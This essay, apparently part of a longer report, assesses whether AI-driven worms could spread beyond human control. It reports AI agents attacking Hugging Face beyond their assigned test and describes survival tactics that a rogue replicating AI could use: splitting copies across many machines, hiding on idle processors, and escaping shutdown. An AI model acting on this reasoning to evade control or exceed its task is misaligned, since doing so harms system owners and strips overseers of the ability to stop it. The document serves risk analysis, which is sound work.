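Criminals don't need an AI model to make a worm that spreads through software packages. Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to that developer's other packages and spread to people who installed them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. A second version followed in November.

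Unlike the Mythos 5 package, Shai-Hulud used each stolen key to publish more copies of itself. It followed fixed rules and did no reasoning. A registry can contain such a worm by removing infected packages and cancelling stolen keys, if it does so faster than the worm can find new keys.

In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described several malware programs that use an AI model while they run. One, PROMPTFLUX, was written to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It also tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared folders. Google considered it experimental and saw no sign that it could yet break into a victim's computer or network. Russian state hackers had used another, PROMPTSTEAL, against targets in Ukraine. It used a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face to generate commands for collecting files.

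If a program relies on a hosted model, the model's host can cut off its access, a weakness similar to a botnet's reliance on a central server. PromptLock avoided this by using an open-weight model. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. No criminal was known to have used it.

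None of these cases is a confirmed AI-driven worm in the wild, meaning one that works out how to break into each new machine, as the prototype by Guan and colleagues did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents chose their own methods of attack but are not known to have copied themselves. Shai-Hulud did copy itself, but it could not devise new methods. PROMPTFLUX also copied itself, and it used an AI model to disguise its code rather than to break into other computers.

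Such a worm could still exist. AI companies can look for misuse of their own models, as Anthropic did in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) for attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. But a worm that ran an open-weight model on hijacked machines would not appear in those companies' records. Somebody would have to find it on an infected computer or notice its traffic, and then show that a model was choosing the attacks.

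## What forecasters and critics infer from the record

No AI-driven worm has been confirmed outside a laboratory, so any estimate of the danger depends on judgement. Halstead and Righetti collected such judgements in a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute.

### A survey about worms that people build with AI

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered a second round that winter. All the respondents had received a 16-page summary of the research, which left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

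The first round compared two scenarios for 2026. In the baseline, AI stops improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that leading AI models enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to write exploits as powerful as EternalBlue. This scenario also assumes that anyone can download the models and that they have no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Baseline | With AI help |
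|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same chance: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same damage: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The 12% and 5% follow from the reported 3.5-fold and threefold increases. For comparison, NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 to have caused $10 billion in damage, which is one in 17 years, or about 6% a year.

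The damage estimates fit the record much less well. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost less than $1 billion a year averaged over those 17 years, so even the baseline figures are more than ten times too high by that standard. Halstead and Righetti themselves find them implausible. Extreme outcomes explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly cost. Forecasters cannot tell from past worms whether 0.1% is about right or ten times too high.

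Halstead and Righetti also built a model that divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiplied the chance that it could launch a destructive worm within a year by the chance that at least one member would want to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If each of the five classes has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. In this model, AI help adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected cost, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the likely damage. The formula treats the classes as independent, although some things, such as how well Windows resists worms, affect them all. If the five classes always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 5%, so the model probably overstates the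 risk somewhat.

The respondents agreed more about the size of the risk than about who would cause it, and they differed widely on how willing states are to release such worms and how capable criminal groups are. The median respondent in each group thought the risk would fall if companies kept models behind their own safeguards or gave defenders a four-month head start before public release. But some expected little effect, because skilled attackers could steal a model and strip out its safeguards, and four months might be too short to fix everything the defenders found.

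Halstead and Righetti think the forecasts of when AI will meet the condition in the second scenario are out of date. The median dates were 2031 (experts) and 2029 (superforecasters), though the body of their study gives 2032 and 2030 without explaining the difference. Respondents answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times, according to Anthropic. None of the exploits Anthropic has described is as powerful as the scenario requires. For example, one took full control of FreeBSD servers without any action by a user, but too few machines run FreeBSD. Still, Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition.

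The survey covers only worms that cannot change their own code after release. Its forecasts are about people using AI to write a worm like WannaCry, which a patch could still stop. The forecasts give some indication of how many people might be able to release a worm, but almost none of how hard it would be to stop one that adapts. Halstead and Righetti cite Conficker as an example of the self-changing worms they excluded, but people wrote each of its new versions.

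### The argument from past worms

Guan and colleagues contrast worms that patches can stop with one that devises a new attack for each target. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a similar case about AI systems that would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state. They note that WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage with "no adaptive logic", and infer that software that can adjust its attacks could do worse.

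Combined with the histories of botnets and clean-up campaigns, their reasoning gives an argument with four premises:

1. People stopped past worms by fixing a limited set of flaws, or were lucky.
2. Clean-up failed where owners did nothing.
3. Human operators did the adapting, and the police could arrest them.
4. An AI-driven worm would carry its ability to adapt with it.

If all four are true, a patch or an arrest may not be enough to stop such a worm, though something else might.

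### The worms nobody remembers

The first premise rests on famous cases. Halstead and Righetti use Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. The list includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and that someone publicly claimed had cost more than $800 million. A worm that firewalls stopped within an hour would not qualify, so the list consists of worms that got past general defences. This makes patching a particular flaw look more important than it usually is.

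General defences have also improved. In *AI Replication*, an essay sceptical of runaway AI, Rohlf (2024) gives several reasons why worms became rarer. Operating systems gained protections that make many flaws harder to exploit, defenders got better at detecting and sinkholing worms, and the machines on the internet became more varied. Attackers also began saving their best exploits for spying. Most of these changes help even when defenders don't know which flaw a worm uses.

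Later worms appear to have taken more effort to write. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU in 2000 and two person-months for Sasser in 2004. They put WannaCry and NotPetya at a person-year or more of work by people with state-level skills.

So the first premise is too simple. But the rise in effort is less reassuring than it seems, because AI may reduce that effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that most known cyber operations have achieved less than strategists expected, mainly because experts are scarce, and that AI will ease the shortage. Worms have been rare since 2005 partly because people find some of the work difficult, and they may not stay rare if software does that work. The list is also biased in the other direction, since it leaves out any worm that spread undetected.

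### Machines whose owners would notice

Conficker and PlugX support the second premise well, but they ran on ordinary computers. Rohlf's main objection is that an AI system would have to pay for or steal the powerful processors it needs.

Rohlf thinks an AI agent could pay for rented computers by doing freelance work, finding software flaws for rewards, or committing crimes. He expects legal work to cover the cost of running copies but not of training new models. Renting would also give defenders a means of control they lacked against Conficker, because a hosting company can close an account and switch off the machine without the customer's help.

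Stealing computing power avoids that problem, and Guan and colleagues use this point to answer the objection about cost. The AI system would still have to find suitable machines and stay on them. Dubber and Lazar address the objection that the traffic from copying such large models would expose the copies. They reply that in several major breaches, including one at AT&T in 2024, intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. An AI system could also install the full model only on idle processors and leave tiny programs everywhere else.

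The breaches are good evidence that a single large transfer can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that a model could keep running unnoticed, because it would use electricity and processing time that somebody pays for. It would be hardest to detect on idle processors, but a worm that could use only those could spread to far fewer machines than Conficker could.

Dubber and Lazar also argue that if an AI system split its model across many machines and kept spare copies of each part, defenders would have to find every fragment. A simple calculation, not taken from their paper, suggests that this depends on the size of the network. Suppose the model has 15 parts, one to a machine, like the model that Anthropic's researchers ran on 15 TV boxes. If there are r copies of each part, and defenders clean each machine with probability q, the chance that at least one copy of every part survives is

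(1 − q^r)^15

If a model is split into 15 parts, with three copies of each spread across 45 machines, cleaning 90% of the machines leaves almost no chance of a working model. With 50 copies of each part, on 750 machines, the chance is 93%. The machines holding the surviving parts would still have to connect to one another, and defenders might do better by concentrating on one part than by cleaning machines at random. Even so, Dubber and Lazar are right to worry about large networks, where cleaning 90% of the machines might achieve little.

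### Human purposes

The third premise has the weakest historical support, because the police caught so few of the people who ran major botnets. Rohlf still accepts its implication for AI, writing that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." He concludes that societies rely too heavily on the threat of arrest and should make computers harder to attack.

One objection is that people wrote and released every known worm, and had reasons for doing so. Halstead and Righetti classify the 17 worms on their list by motive. Four were clearly meant to make money, and two to damage particular targets. Others seem to have been meant to cause widespread disruption or show off their creators' skill, and the motives for five are unknown.

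Some attackers' own goals restrained them. Criminals lose interest when a botnet stops making money, as Conficker's creators may have done. States have to consider retaliation and the chance that a worm will damage their own computers. Fear of prison can still influence a person's decision to release an AI-driven worm, even though an arrest afterwards would not stop the copies. The argument from past worms therefore counts against arrest as a remedy but not against deterrence.

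The effect of deterrence would depend on who can build such a worm. Before 2005, when building one took little skill, hobbyists released worms despite the risk of prosecution. Several survey respondents expected less skilled attackers to cause enormous damage by accident because they would target their attacks poorly.

An AI agent that spread on its own initiative might have no human purpose behind it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats this as a separate danger that faces barriers beyond those facing a worm somebody releases. There is little precedent for it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but they were working on a test that people had set. No real outbreak has resembled the one in RAND's crisis exercise, in which the spreading agents had no known motive.

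### Defenders have AI too

Laboratory tests give the fourth premise some support, but defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. Rohlf expects AI to help defenders significantly and attackers only marginally. He adds that an attacking agent usually can't see enough of a remote system to find new flaws in it, which is why human intruders often trick employees instead.

That obstacle matters less for software that anyone can obtain and study at leisure, and it doesn't protect a machine with a default password. Rohlf also wrote in October 2024 that no existing model could do the hacking that replication would require. The break-in at Hugging Face and the exploits Anthropic reported for Mythos make that claim out of date. But he saw a nearer risk that an AI agent would find weaknesses in the isolated environment meant to contain it, because it can examine that environment directly.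 This is close to what happened at OpenAI, although he had also described securing such systems as "fairly straightforward".

Halstead and Righetti think the balance will change over time. AI helps people write both exploits and patches faster, but it does much less to get patches installed. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days or more to install a patch. People are faster now, at least when they know about an attack. After hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, owners had patched 80% of the servers within ten days and over 92% within 23 days.

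Halstead and Righetti expect a new AI model with strong hacking skills to raise the risk for two weeks to three months. After about six to twelve months, defenders should begin to benefit, as software its makers have tested with AI replaces older versions. This testing works best if the defenders' tools find the same flaws as the attackers' tools, which is uncertain.

The estimate is for worms with fixed exploits. An adaptive worm could keep looking for remaining weaknesses, including the last few per cent of unpatched servers and mistakes that have no patch. Defensive AI helps most on machines that someone already maintains, so it is a much better argument against the fourth premise than against the second.

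### If an AI system had already spread

METR published a threat model for "rogue replication" in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that cites METR's work, warns that an AI system able to replicate reliably could escape human control permanently, and that shutting down servers would then be ineffective. The claim about servers is too strong. Shutting one down would still stop the copy running on it, but people could no longer stop every copy from one place.

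The overview also shows how quickly such assessments become outdated. It reported that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks lasting about two and a quarter hours, and estimated that autonomous replication would require completing tasks that last weeks. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is still well short of weeks but is the most its tests could reliably measure.

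If patches, arrests and ordinary clean-up had all failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, examines three that a single country could in principle attempt quickly:

- setting off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area;
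- shutting down the internet worldwide;
- releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system.

According to a Deep News summary, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), RAND found none of the three reliable and warned of catastrophic side effects.

Two of these options have small-scale precedents in past worm outbreaks. Sites that shut off their email during the Morris and WannaCry outbreaks missed advice they needed, and a worldwide shutdown would cut off everyone trying to coordinate the response. Welchia, the counter-worm of 2003, is a crude precedent for an AI hunter. The hunter might cause less disruption, but it would have to act on other people's computers.

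A government would need to know what it was facing before choosing any of these measures. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of its crisis exercise, identified attribution as a key need. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, nobody would have known where to send a shutdown order until OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

Dubber and Lazar put more weight on preparation. They recommend dividing the networks that run water and power systems into separate segments and keeping manual controls that work when the computers don't. Dividing networks this way would have limited NotPetya's damage at Maersk, and it doesn't require knowing how an attacker will get in.

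### Are worms the nearest precedent?

Software has run out of control without spreading. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, started using new code on its order system, but an employee had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server began sending unintended orders, which led to millions of trades and a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.

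Knight's program did far more than its owner intended, faster than people could react. But it ran only on the firm's own machines and did nothing to prevent staff from switching it off. Staff took 45 minutes to stop it because they didn't know what was wrong. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off the old code there too and made the losses worse.

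| | Exceeded intent | Copied itself | Could its owner or author stop it? | Changed its methods without human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's program, 2012 | Yes | No | Yes, after about 45 minutes | No |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Yes | Not as far as anyone has shown | Yes, once OpenAI knew they were its own | Yes |
| Laboratory worm built by Guan and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, on an isolated network | A few times |

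The closest precedent depends on the stage of an incident. While an AI system is still on its developer's computers, Knight Capital is the better comparison. In the July incident, OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents but took days to identify all of them, much as Knight's staff had the authority but couldn't find the fault. Worms become the closer precedent only once working copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control, where it no longer has the authority to stop them.

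Neither precedent includes software that adapts to counter the people trying to stop it. Knight's program did nothing to resist its operators, and Conficker blocked security tools only in ways its developers had written in advance. The human operators of Emotet and TrickBot are a closer match than any worm for an opponent that changes its plans in response, although they needed sleep, money and somewhere to live beyond the reach of the police.
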